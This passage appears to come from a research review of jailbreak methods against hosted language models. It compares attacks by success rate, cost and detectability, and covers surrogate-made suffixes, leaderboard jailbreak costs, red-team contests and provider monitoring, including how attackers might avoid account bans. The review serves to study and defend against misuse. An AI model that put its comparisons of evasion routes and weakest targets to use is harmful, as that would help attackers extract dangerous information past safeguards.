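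The same experiment suggests why small attacker models benefit from retraining. With the same number of attempts, PAIR and TAP succeeded on only 5% to 25% of requests, much less than sampling 120 fresh prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model apparently couldn't make much use of the refusals it read, whereas the hosted reasoning models in Kritz and colleagues' study could. Retraining may let a weak model learn from failures that a stronger model could learn from just by reading them. If so, retraining matters most to an attacker who has no access to a stronger model. Hu and colleagues did not compare their retrained model with a hosted model persuaded to write attacks, which would show the marginal uplift from retraining.

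Retraining can expose the attack to the target's provider. The attacker needs a score for every attempt, and Hu and colleagues got it from the target's replies, so a hosted provider would receive all 120 attempts on each request. A provider that bans accounts after repeated harmful requests might well stop the training before it worked. Training against an open model instead would hide the attempts, but the result would again have to transfer to the closed model. The only closed model Hu and colleagues targeted was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

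## Side-by-side tests of attack methods

A few experiments tested several attack methods under the same conditions. This avoids most of the problems of comparing success rates across papers and comes closer to measuring marginal uplift.

### What a fair test holds equal

A fair test uses the same model version, safeguard layers, requests and judge for every attack. It also sends the unaltered requests as many times as the altered ones, because repetition alone gets some of them answered.

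The budget is harder to equalise. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a testing toolkit, separates the computation used to find a prompt from the computation used to sample replies to it. Best-of-N uses almost no computation to find a prompt and a lot to sample replies, while GCG does the opposite. A standard GCG run tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to make one suffix. Making the suffix on a surrogate takes almost no queries to the hosted model but far more computation than copying a template from a forum, so how much of the budget it uses depends on whether the budget counts queries or computation.

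Calculating the gradients is a small part of that computation. When Ehghaghi and colleagues varied their assumption about how much computation gradients require, the total for a GCG step on a large model changed by only about 1%, because most of it goes to testing candidates. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreak robustness, found that the attack that used the most tokens in its comparison often needed hundreds of thousands to refine its prompts, while templates needed few. Token use also varies among attacks that use a model to write prompts. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), PAIR had a high success rate but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM, which did nearly as well by rewording a request and hiding it inside another task.

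### Surrogates, templates and attack-writing models

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt at a common test. It supplied a set of harmful requests, a model trained to judge the responses, and working versions of attacks from different families, including GCG and PAIR. It did not give the attacks equal budgets, and later researchers have mostly used its requests and judge to build stricter comparisons.

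*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* used HarmBench's judge to compare suffixes made on surrogates with hand-made templates and attack-writing models. All of them faced the same 100 requests. The table gives the share of requests answered at least once, taking the best method of each kind for each target:

| Method | Tries per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 15 | 7% | 5% |
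| Suffix made on a surrogate (best of four methods) | 15 | 16% | 5% |
| "Adaptive" | 15 | 9% | 44% |
| Template that dictates the style of the reply (best of three) | 5 | 38% | 8% |
| Template that disguises the request (best of four) | 36 | 98% | 60% |
| Attack-writing model (best of four) | 80 | 87% | 17% |
| Unaltered request | 80 | 11% | 9% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the best surrogate-made suffixes did no better than sending the plain request 15 times. On GPT-4o, the suffixes got nine more requests answered than plain requests did, but a hand-made template got 31 more with a third as many tries. The disguise templates had more tries than the suffixes, but extra tries alone can't explain why the templates did better, since even sending the plain request 80 times got only about one request in ten answered.

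In this comparison, gradients from surrogate models gave attackers no marginal uplift as a stand-alone attack, because templates did better on both targets. The suffixes might still have worked on a few requests where the templates failed. Both targets are now old, and they were tested with reasoning turned off.

### Equal computation and equally natural text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared five attacks by the computation they used and by how natural their prompts looked. Naturalness matters because a provider can easily filter out gibberish.

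To measure naturalness, the researchers counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of text. For a stretch of $W$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/(W-1)},$$

which is high when the text contains rare pairs. Their filter rejected any prompt with an unusually high perplexity over eight tokens, using a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text passed. It stopped nearly all the original GCG suffixes. The researchers then adapted every attack to pass the filter and ran it directly on ten open models, with 300 HarmBench requests:

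| Attack | How it searches | Average, no filter | Average, adapted to filter | Llama-3.1-8B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Hand-written template plus a suffix guided by token probabilities | 89% | 82% | 96% |
| GCG | Suffix guided by gradients | 28% | 24% | 7% |
| AutoDAN | Text evolved with the help of a language model | 22% | 19% | 2% |
| PAIR | Attack-writing model | 13% | 13% | 3% |
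| BEAST | Suffix sampled from likely tokens | 10% | 10% | 6% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that optimising a prompt token by token works better than having a language model write it. This holds on average, but the most successful method, Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, uses no gradients. GCG, which had full access to the weights, got only 7% of requests answered on Llama-3.1-8B. PAIR may have scored low because it used an old open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, to write its attacks. Later experiments with stronger attack-writing models did much better.

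The judge agreed with human labels on 92% of 2,000 replies, so its errors can't explain a gap as large as 82% to 24%. Adapting the attacks to get past the filter took only modest extra computation. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, it raised the median computation by about half and cut random search's success rate from 90% to 62%.

The team also tested attacks developed on other models against OpenAI's GPT models, and reports that transfer stayed high for most targets even with stricter filters. But each attack combined a suffix with the hand-written template, and the template alone had already worked on every request to GPT-3.5 in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests.

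### Four kinds of attacker against the same defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported that almost no attack succeeded. They tuned each attack to the defence and gave it plenty of computation. Most of the defences let through more than 90% of attacks:

| Method | Model doing the attacking | Defences tested | Success |
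|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (GCG) | None | 1 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | A closed model with no safety training | 4 | 98% and 100% on the two jailbreak defences |
| Evolutionary search | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 71% to 99% for seven defences around Gemini 2.5 Pro; 96% on a hardened open model |
| People in a contest | None | 8 | At least one person succeeded in every scenario |

Only one defence, a protective text added to the prompt, was tested against both the gradient attack and reinforcement learning. Their success rates were practically equal, at 96% and 98% respectively. The gradients came from the defended model itself, so the 96% doesn't measure how well attacks transfer between models. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other three methods.

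Human contestants and the evolutionary search attacked the same 29 scenarios, all prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. As a group, the contestants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. But hundreds of people had a chance to find a successful attack, and the search ran only once per scenario. Three contestants tried every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So a skilled person and a good automated search looked about equally strong in 2025.

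None of the attacking models had open weights. The search worked with an ordinary commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which an attacker could rent. Outsiders can't do the same for reinforcement learning, because they can't obtain a closed model that hasn't had safety training or adjust its weights after each round. Their nearest substitute is an open-weight model with its refusals removed. If reinforcement learning is much stronger than search, open weights give outsiders something they couldn't otherwise get. The two methods were tested on different defences, though, so their success rates don't show whether it is.

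The automated attackers also had more feedback than a well-defended hosted service provides. Against the jailbreak defences, reinforcement learning used the probability the target assigned to a harmful answer. Against separate detectors, the search had access to the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. The high success rates are good evidence that the published defences are weak, but we can infer little from them about what an outsider could do to Claude Fable 5.

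### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested recent hosted models with their providers' safeguards in place. They split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500. None of these combinations used a surrogate's gradients, and the test excluded attacks that adapt to the target, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

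Each combination first faced eight requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If at least half of a domain's requests worked, the testers tried 24 more, and if half of those worked, they ran all 72 requests for that domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as universal jailbreaks:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
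|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. Skill therefore made a large difference on the weaker models, without the use of an open-weight model. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that the random combinations had exposed.

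Some of the difference between models probably comes from their safeguard classifiers. The testers recorded how often each service blocked the plain requests before the model had written anything. Fable 5 blocked all of them in every domain. Gemini blocked nearly all the biology requests but none of the cyber ones, and Grok followed a similar pattern. The random combinations produced no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models. But classifiers can't explain all of the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few chemical requests at that stage and still resisted every combination.

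The biology result may also be partly due to the judge, which missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled. If it missed them at that rate across the whole test, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. But the judge probably does better on complete, detailed answers, and the red-teamer did find ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look more reliable, since people who read 100 replies from each company's previous models found no jailbreaks.

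Open-weight models helped only with preparation. The jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted and refined requests and answered each one ten times, and the testers built the marking scheme from the answers that complied. An attacker with the same model might get some of this help without using a hosted service, though nobody checked whether the answers were accurate.

### From jailbreak counts to dollars

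The leaderboard's best-known figures are the average costs of finding a universal jailbreak, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues calculated them by dividing their spending on random combinations by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by the number found for that model gives spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

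That method fails for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because it would mean dividing by zero. But finding nothing in a long search still limits how common successes can be. If each of $n$ combinations works independently with probability $p$, the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of this is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

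After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such combinations work, so an attacker drawing at random would need to test at least 333 on average. Timm and colleagues multiply the number of combinations by the cost of testing each one to get a lower bound of about $14,200.

This is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If the true average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent half that would have a 39% chance of success. The bound also grows with the amount of testing, since twice as many failures would double it even if the safeguards stayed the same. In biology, Grok, Gemini and Fable 5 all have the same $14,200 bound, so it can't show which of them is hardest to break. The bound applies only to random draws from this set of techniques, and an adaptive attack might cost far less or fail altogether.

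The $58 and the $14,200 come from different calculations, so the ratio of 245 between them is misleading. For a like-for-like comparison, Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who screens combinations cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first success:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | above $14,200 |
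| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | above $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | above $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | above $14,200 |

This model discounts near-duplicates, which the simple average counts as separate finds. On these figures, breaking Fable 5 costs at least 69 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok, depending on the domain. The estimate for a single domain depends heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, whereas the table gives $206, the highest cost among Grok's four weak domains. The announcement also implies that $58 broke Grok in every domain, but the test found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

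These figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit and replacing banned accounts, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### Shopping for the weakest model

An attacker refused by one company's model can try another company's, so if several hosted models could do the job, the attacker only needs to break the cheapest one. For a chemical request within Grok 4.5's abilities, that cost about $102 in July 2026, and making Fable 5 ten times harder to break wouldn't have changed the price. For this reason, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security depends on the weakest frontier models within an attacker's reach.

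In four of the five domains, an attacker could break a leading hosted model for a few hundred dollars using known techniques, so an open-weight model could add little, whether as an attack tool or as a replacement. The exception is biology, where random combinations of techniques provided no cheap way to break any of the four models.

Trying other models doesn't help an attacker who needs something only the strongest model can do. If Fable 5 can find a software flaw that Grok and Gemini can't, the attacker has to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

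### The missing experiment

Nobody has published a matched test of all the routes on a current, fully defended hosted model. The leaderboard used such models but tried only fixed combinations of techniques. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* included suffixes made with surrogate models and models that write attacks, but it left out the strongest hosted models for reasons that would affect any outside team. Almost every attack failed in pilot runs, so there was little to compare. The tests were also expensive, and providers may tighten filters on accounts that break the rules, so the first attack tested can make the next one look less effective.

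A provider could avoid the second problem by giving testers accounts with fixed settings. The test would then compare suffixes from large surrogates, practice on an open model, open and hosted attack writers, query-only search, and a person working by hand, with the same limits on money, working time and blocked requests for each route. It would also record which requests each route got answered, so that testers could calculate the value of combining routes.

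A smaller uplift takes more requests to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 12%, as in the earlier example of a strongly guarded model, the testers would need about 100 requests per route. Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% would take more than 1,100 per route. People would also have to read every reply the judge counted, because the judge raises false alarms.

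## Measurements of what providers can detect

Finding a jailbreak takes trial and error, and a provider can see only the attempts made on its own service. The search behind the 2023 transfer attack took 513,000 model evaluations, all on two open models, according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed a similar number of queries but sent all of them to the provider under attack.

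| Route | Private trial and error | Queries the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix made on surrogates | about 513,000 evaluations | none during the search, then up to 100 per request |
| Practice on an open model | up to 100 attempts per request | one per finished conversation |
| Query-only search | none | hundreds of thousands for one universal jailbreak, or up to 10,000 per request for Best-of-N |
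| Prompts written by hand | none | usually few, spread over days or weeks |

Hand-written attacks on strong safeguards can also leave many traces. According to Davies and colleagues, the people who spent 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers had more than 300,000 chat interactions, about 80 an hour. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum leaves far fewer traces, because other people made the failed attempts.

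### Filters for improbable text

Gradient searches produce suffixes that are easy to recognise because they are gibberish. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity, meaning that a language model gives their tokens low probability on average. They set the threshold so that harmful requests without a suffix would pass. On five open models, at most 1% of requests with a gradient-search suffix got through.

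The filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the text ten tokens at a time. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to block outright and suggested using the flags to help identify malicious users. The later filter based on token pairs raised far fewer false alarms on ordinary text. But *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics also have high perplexity, so programmers could often trigger false alarms.

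Attackers soon learnt to write more natural suffixes. Jain and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text to the search, but the attack stopped working before most suffixes could pass the stricter filter. *AutoDAN* (2023), a gradient-based method distinct from the attack of the same name compared earlier, produced readable suffixes with a perplexity of 12, against a median of 126 for ordinary prompts. A filter would have had to block more than 90% of ordinary prompts to bring its success rate below 60%. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 23 for its most fluent suffixes and 29,885 for GCG's. It finds that filters like those proposed in 2023 by Jain and colleagues and by Alon and Kamfonas miss the fluent ones.

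*Snare* includes a more recent test on three small open models. The table shows the average share of 100 harmful requests that the models answered. WildGuard is an open safeguard classifier that checks requests for harmful meaning.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (gibberish suffix) | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Suffix optimised for transfer | 69% | 38% | under 1% |
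| The other AutoDAN (readable text) | 46% | 46% | 2% |
| Hand-written template plus searched suffix | 85% | 85% | 0% |

The perplexity filter did nothing against the last two attacks, while WildGuard stopped almost everything. Checking replies also helps. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, a classifier that read the model's answers cut the success rate of GCG from 65% to 9% and of the paper's own suffixes from 77% to 18%. However, none of these attacks was designed to beat the classifiers.

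Providers therefore can't see a gradient search while it runs on a surrogate, but the search usually produces gibberish prompts that are easy to spot. Attackers can avoid that problem by practising on an open model with readable prompts. Gibberish isn't always caught, though. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also produces random-looking text, which got past the safeguards of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

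### Marking attacks made on a surrogate

*Snare* proposes a way to trace suffixes back to the open model used to make them. The model's developer retrains it slightly so that a suffix search either stalls or drifts towards 100 rare tokens, called traps. Anyone with the list of traps can then check incoming prompts for them.

Attacks on the retrained models succeeded in 124 of 1,500 attempts, and 109 of the successful prompts (88%) contained a trap. But one attack method produced 91 of those 109. Only 18 of the 33 successful prompts from the other four methods (55%) contained a trap.

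*Snare* also tested suffixes from the retrained models on other models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Suffixes from the retrained Qwen and Vicuna stayed traceable and worked on closed models about as often as suffixes from the original versions. Suffixes from the retrained Llama-3 were not traceable, and their average success rate on closed models fell from 15% to 11%. *Snare* reports only whether each retrained model's transferred suffixes were traceable, so it's unclear what share of them a hosted provider would catch.

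The larger difficulty is that attackers can choose surrogate models without traps, and many are already available. Tracing works only if the surrogate's developer has added traps and shared the list with hosted providers. Traps also can't mark readable prompts written by a person or an attack-writing model.

False matches might also be a problem. Traps appeared in 0.2% of harmless texts for two of the models and 5% for Vicuna, but those texts were encyclopedia passages and general-knowledge questions. The researchers chose tokens that are rare in prose, but the token they give as an example is common in code, so false matches could be much more frequent in programmers' prompts.

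### Monitoring across messages and accounts

An attack that looks innocent one message at a time may be visible over a whole conversation, but in one test, adding up harm scores across turns did not reliably reveal jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a running total of per-message harm scores, using 6,000 conversations with six models. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and in 15% of the others. In role-play attacks, every message can be polite while the harmful framing builds up gradually, so the running total misses it.

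Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* with a monitor that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. They measured the chance that the monitor ranks a random misuser above a random harmless user. Guessing would give 0.5. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, the score rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

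Those figures are for harmful tasks that the attacker had split into harmless-looking pieces. Ordinary jailbreak prompts were easier to detect. A standard classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces, so a jailbreak prepared offline may still be detectable when the attacker uses it. Mixing in many harmless queries weakened every monitor that Brown and colleagues tried.

Their method also requires the provider to know which queries come from the same person. *TwinGate* (2026) reports that its monitor, which is designed to work without that information, substantially outperforms earlier defences. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when accounts could not be linked, no monitor they tested stopped misuse without also affecting ordinary users.

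The most detailed measurements of detection across multiple accounts are for attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, rather than for jailbreaks. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, hid simulated 50-account campaigns in real chat traffic. The best monitors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none.

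However, the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each simulated week, whereas they would make up 0.05% of 100,000 accounts. Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5% or lower. One monitor also raised false alarms in about 80% of weeks because several harmless accounts were running the same standard maths test.

A jailbreak search should be easier to detect than model copying, because it repeatedly sets off safeguard classifiers. Providers can also use payment details and network addresses, which Khilar's monitors did not have. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that such details helped trace three copying campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The smallest involved about 150,000 exchanges, less than a quarter of the number of queries that Boundary Point Jailbreaking sent to Anthropic.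 Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or nearly 700 per account.

A provider can connect queries only while it still has them. Anthropic gives Best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across many requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the models that need safeguards of this kind.

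A 30-day window is long enough to expose a large search. An attacker who spread 660,000 queries evenly over a year would still send about 54,000 in any 30-day window. Someone who tries a few hand-written prompts each month gives the provider far fewer queries to connect.

### How many accounts a search uses up

Suppose a search sends $N$ queries, the provider flags a share $f$ of them, and it closes each account after $k$ flags. The search then uses up about

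$$A = \frac{fN}{k}$$

accounts. For the 660,000 queries sent to Anthropic's system, this gives:

| Flags before closure | 10% of queries flagged | 50% flagged | 90% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,600 accounts | 33,000 | 59,400 |
| 100 | 660 | 3,300 | 5,940 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 330 | 594 |

Davies and colleagues don't report the share flagged ($f$) or a closure threshold ($k$), so both values are assumptions. A share near 50% is plausible because the method is designed to favour test inputs that get past the classifier with only some of its current attacks.

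The middle figure, 3,300 accounts, is far more than most individuals could run, but an organised group could manage it. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. At an assumed price of $5 each, 3,300 replacement accounts would cost $16,500, compared with $330 for the queries. The calculation also treats accounts as unconnected, so the attacker would need more if closing one account led the provider to others.

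The volume of queries could reveal the search even without flags. Each account in Khilar's simulation sent about 33 queries a week, matching typical users in that data. At that rate, 660,000 queries would take 20,000 accounts a week, or nearly 400 accounts a year.

Legitimate users also set off classifiers, so providers can't simply close accounts after a few flags. A security researcher who sends 50 requests a day and has 5% of them flagged would reach ten flags in four days and 100 in 40 days. If the limit were 100 flags, resetting the count each month would protect this researcher, but it would also help a patient attacker.

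### When secrecy is the advantage

An attack prepared offline needs far fewer accounts, even if it rarely transfers. If each finished attack independently works on the hosted model with probability $p$, the attacker can expect $(1-p)/p$ failures before the first success. At a 2% success rate that is 49 failures, so with a limit of 100 flags per account, one account would usually be enough. The attacker would expect to use up 3,300 accounts only if the success rate fell to about one in 330,000.

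Of the 40 conversations practised on gpt-oss-120b, seven worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 26 were fully refused. Even if every refusal had counted as a flag, the whole test would have stayed within one account's limit of 100 flags.

This comparison favours the surrogate in two ways. First, the query-only search produced a universal jailbreak that beat dedicated classifiers, which is more than the surrogate attack achieved. Second, if a classifier blocks every attack developed on the surrogate, $p$ is zero and secrecy doesn't help the attacker.

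Secrecy also matters little against weakly guarded models. About one in 16 random combinations of known techniques was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, so an attacker could well succeed before losing many accounts. A group with thousands of accounts also needs secrecy less. A surrogate probably helps most when a skilled attacker has few accounts and the target model would otherwise take a long live search to break.

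Even that attacker has other ways to avoid attention. Copying a jailbreak from a forum leaves few traces with the provider, and so does practising on another company's less closely watched hosted model. The extra secrecy an open-weight model offers over these options may be small when a suitable jailbreak is already public, but it could be large when the attacker has to develop a new one.

It is more plausible that surrogates help attackers avoid detection than that they raise the success rate against text safeguards, but the case for this rests mainly on arithmetic. No published experiment has counted the flags and account closures that attackers incur with a surrogate and without one. The monitoring results come from small open models, simulated users and model copying. Providers' records could supply better evidence, especially on how many successful jailbreaks come from accounts with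 no earlier flags.

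## Bug bounties and public red-teaming contests

People who enter hacking contests can usually choose their own tools, and prize money gives them a reason to choose the ones that work. If open-weight models gave attackers a large advantage, these contests ought to reveal some of it. But organisers see only what entrants send to the target, so they have no record of open models used in private.

### Anthropic's bounty on its classifiers

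Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers two rounds of attacks by outsiders on early versions of the classifiers that Boundary Point Jailbreaking later beat. The first was a bug bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. For the second round, Anthropic built a lighter version and put it online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons.

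This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and rework the attack for other questions. The other two did not qualify as universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants.

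The main obstacle for entrants was the classifiers, not Claude's own refusals. In a separate automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers.

Anthropic describes the most successful methods only in general terms. Entrants used ciphers to hide answers from the output classifier, set up role-play, replaced suspicious words with harmless ones, and injected instructions. A person can do all of this by hand, without gradients. Practice on an open model would also have been poor preparation for using ciphers, because a downloaded model has no output classifier. Angell and colleagues found that cipher jailbreaks rarely transfer between models.

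Anthropic doesn't report whether any entrants also used an open model, and it couldn't have determined this from its chat records. The records do show that entrants relied heavily on live trial and error. Someone who had done most of the work offline would have needed far fewer live attempts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a successor that uses less compute, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got a model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because if a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average, 1,700 hours of searching would find none about 63% of the time.

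### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute's red team measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives the best-known pair of figures, and Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the team, adds two more comparisons:

| Comparison | Quickest | Slowest |
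|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row compares only two systems, although it is often read as showing that safeguards became 40 times stronger in half a year. The institute doesn't say whether the same company made both. Recent models from different companies differed about tenfold, so some of the 40-fold gap could reflect differences between companies rather than progress over time. But Davies says the team's attacks grew more sophisticated as defences improved, so the older attacks might have needed even longer than seven hours on the second system.

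The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required a new jailbreak. An attacker who can only copy known methods would have broken the first system but probably not the second. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than the experts did to develop a similar jailbreak.

The experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This took them hours, whereas Anthropic's public contest took 3,700 hours to produce one. The systems and standards differ, but skill probably accounts for much of the gap, because most of the hours in an open contest come from people who never get close to a universal jailbreak.

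Open-weight models broke quickly in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. According to FAR.AI's summary of the talk, they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. The institute adds, however, that they took about as long to break as less well-defended hosted models, or as well-defended ones on less protected topics, so an attacker looking for an easy target did not have to download one. These timings are relevant to using an open model in place of a hosted one, but hardly to using it as a surrogate, since being easy to break doesn't make a model a good tool for breaking others.

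The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is close to the seven hours for biological misuse and much longer than the ten minutes that requests outside biology had taken on one earlier model. The difference suggests that OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 records that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

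By contrast, the AI Security Leaderboard found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it recombined known techniques and tested them on a model that OpenAI had already patched. The institute's experts could invent new techniques and adapt them to the target. Together, the two results suggest that the best-defended models now resist known jailbreaks but not a skilled person who has a working day to attack them.

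Unlike a contest organiser, the institute knows whether its experts used open models, but it has published little about its tools. Boundary Point Jailbreaking used no surrogate model. The Star describes another test in which the team sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until the system gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. This kind of attack finds working prompts by trying them on the live service, although an open model could still have written some of them.

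### Manual and automated attacks on a public platform

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a log of how each person worked, which contest reports usually lack. The log comes from Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to make a language model reveal a secret, print a particular phrase or misuse a tool. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

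The researchers counted each pairing of a user with a challenge. Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried entirely by hand and 69.5% of those where they used any automation. The success rate was 76.9% for purely automated work and 63.1% for a mix of manual and automated work. Only 347 pairings involved automation. The paper gives this as 5.2% of users, but the numbers fit 5.2% of roughly 6,600 pairings.

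Automation probably helped, since automated sessions did better on most individual challenges, but the 22-point gap is a poor estimate of how much. People who can write an attack script are likely to be better hackers anyway. The categories also partly reflect persistence. The first sorting rule labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after a few tries was counted as a manual failure. One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. Successful manual sessions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, although Mulla and colleagues point out that people don't bother to automate a challenge they can solve in two minutes.

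The list of targets is more relevant to the question of open models than the success rates are. Of the 23 challenges whose underlying models the paper names, 12 ran on open-weight models such as Mixtral and Llama. A user who worked out which model a challenge used could have downloaded it and practised on it or computed its gradients, without needing attacks to transfer from a different model. The downloaded copy would have lacked the challenge's hidden instructions, but it would still have been a far better practice target than any attacker has for Claude or GPT-6.

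The data can't show whether anyone did this. The researchers inferred automation from the number, timing and content of requests and from the spread of network addresses. A user who ran a long search at home and then pasted in the result would look like a skilled manual player who solved the challenge in a few tries. The 5.2% therefore covers only automation aimed at the live service and excludes any private use of open models.

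### The Gray Swan agent competition

A much larger contest tested whether attacks that succeed against one model also work on others. Gray Swan, a company that hosts AI hacking competitions, ran it in March and April 2025 with the UK institute and several leading developers as sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated jobs. Entrants tried to make an agent break its rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, including at least once against every model for every type of behaviour tested.

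Instructions hidden in material the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Only the typed attacks resemble a user jailbreaking a model, and they often aimed to break a company's rule rather than to obtain dangerous knowledge.

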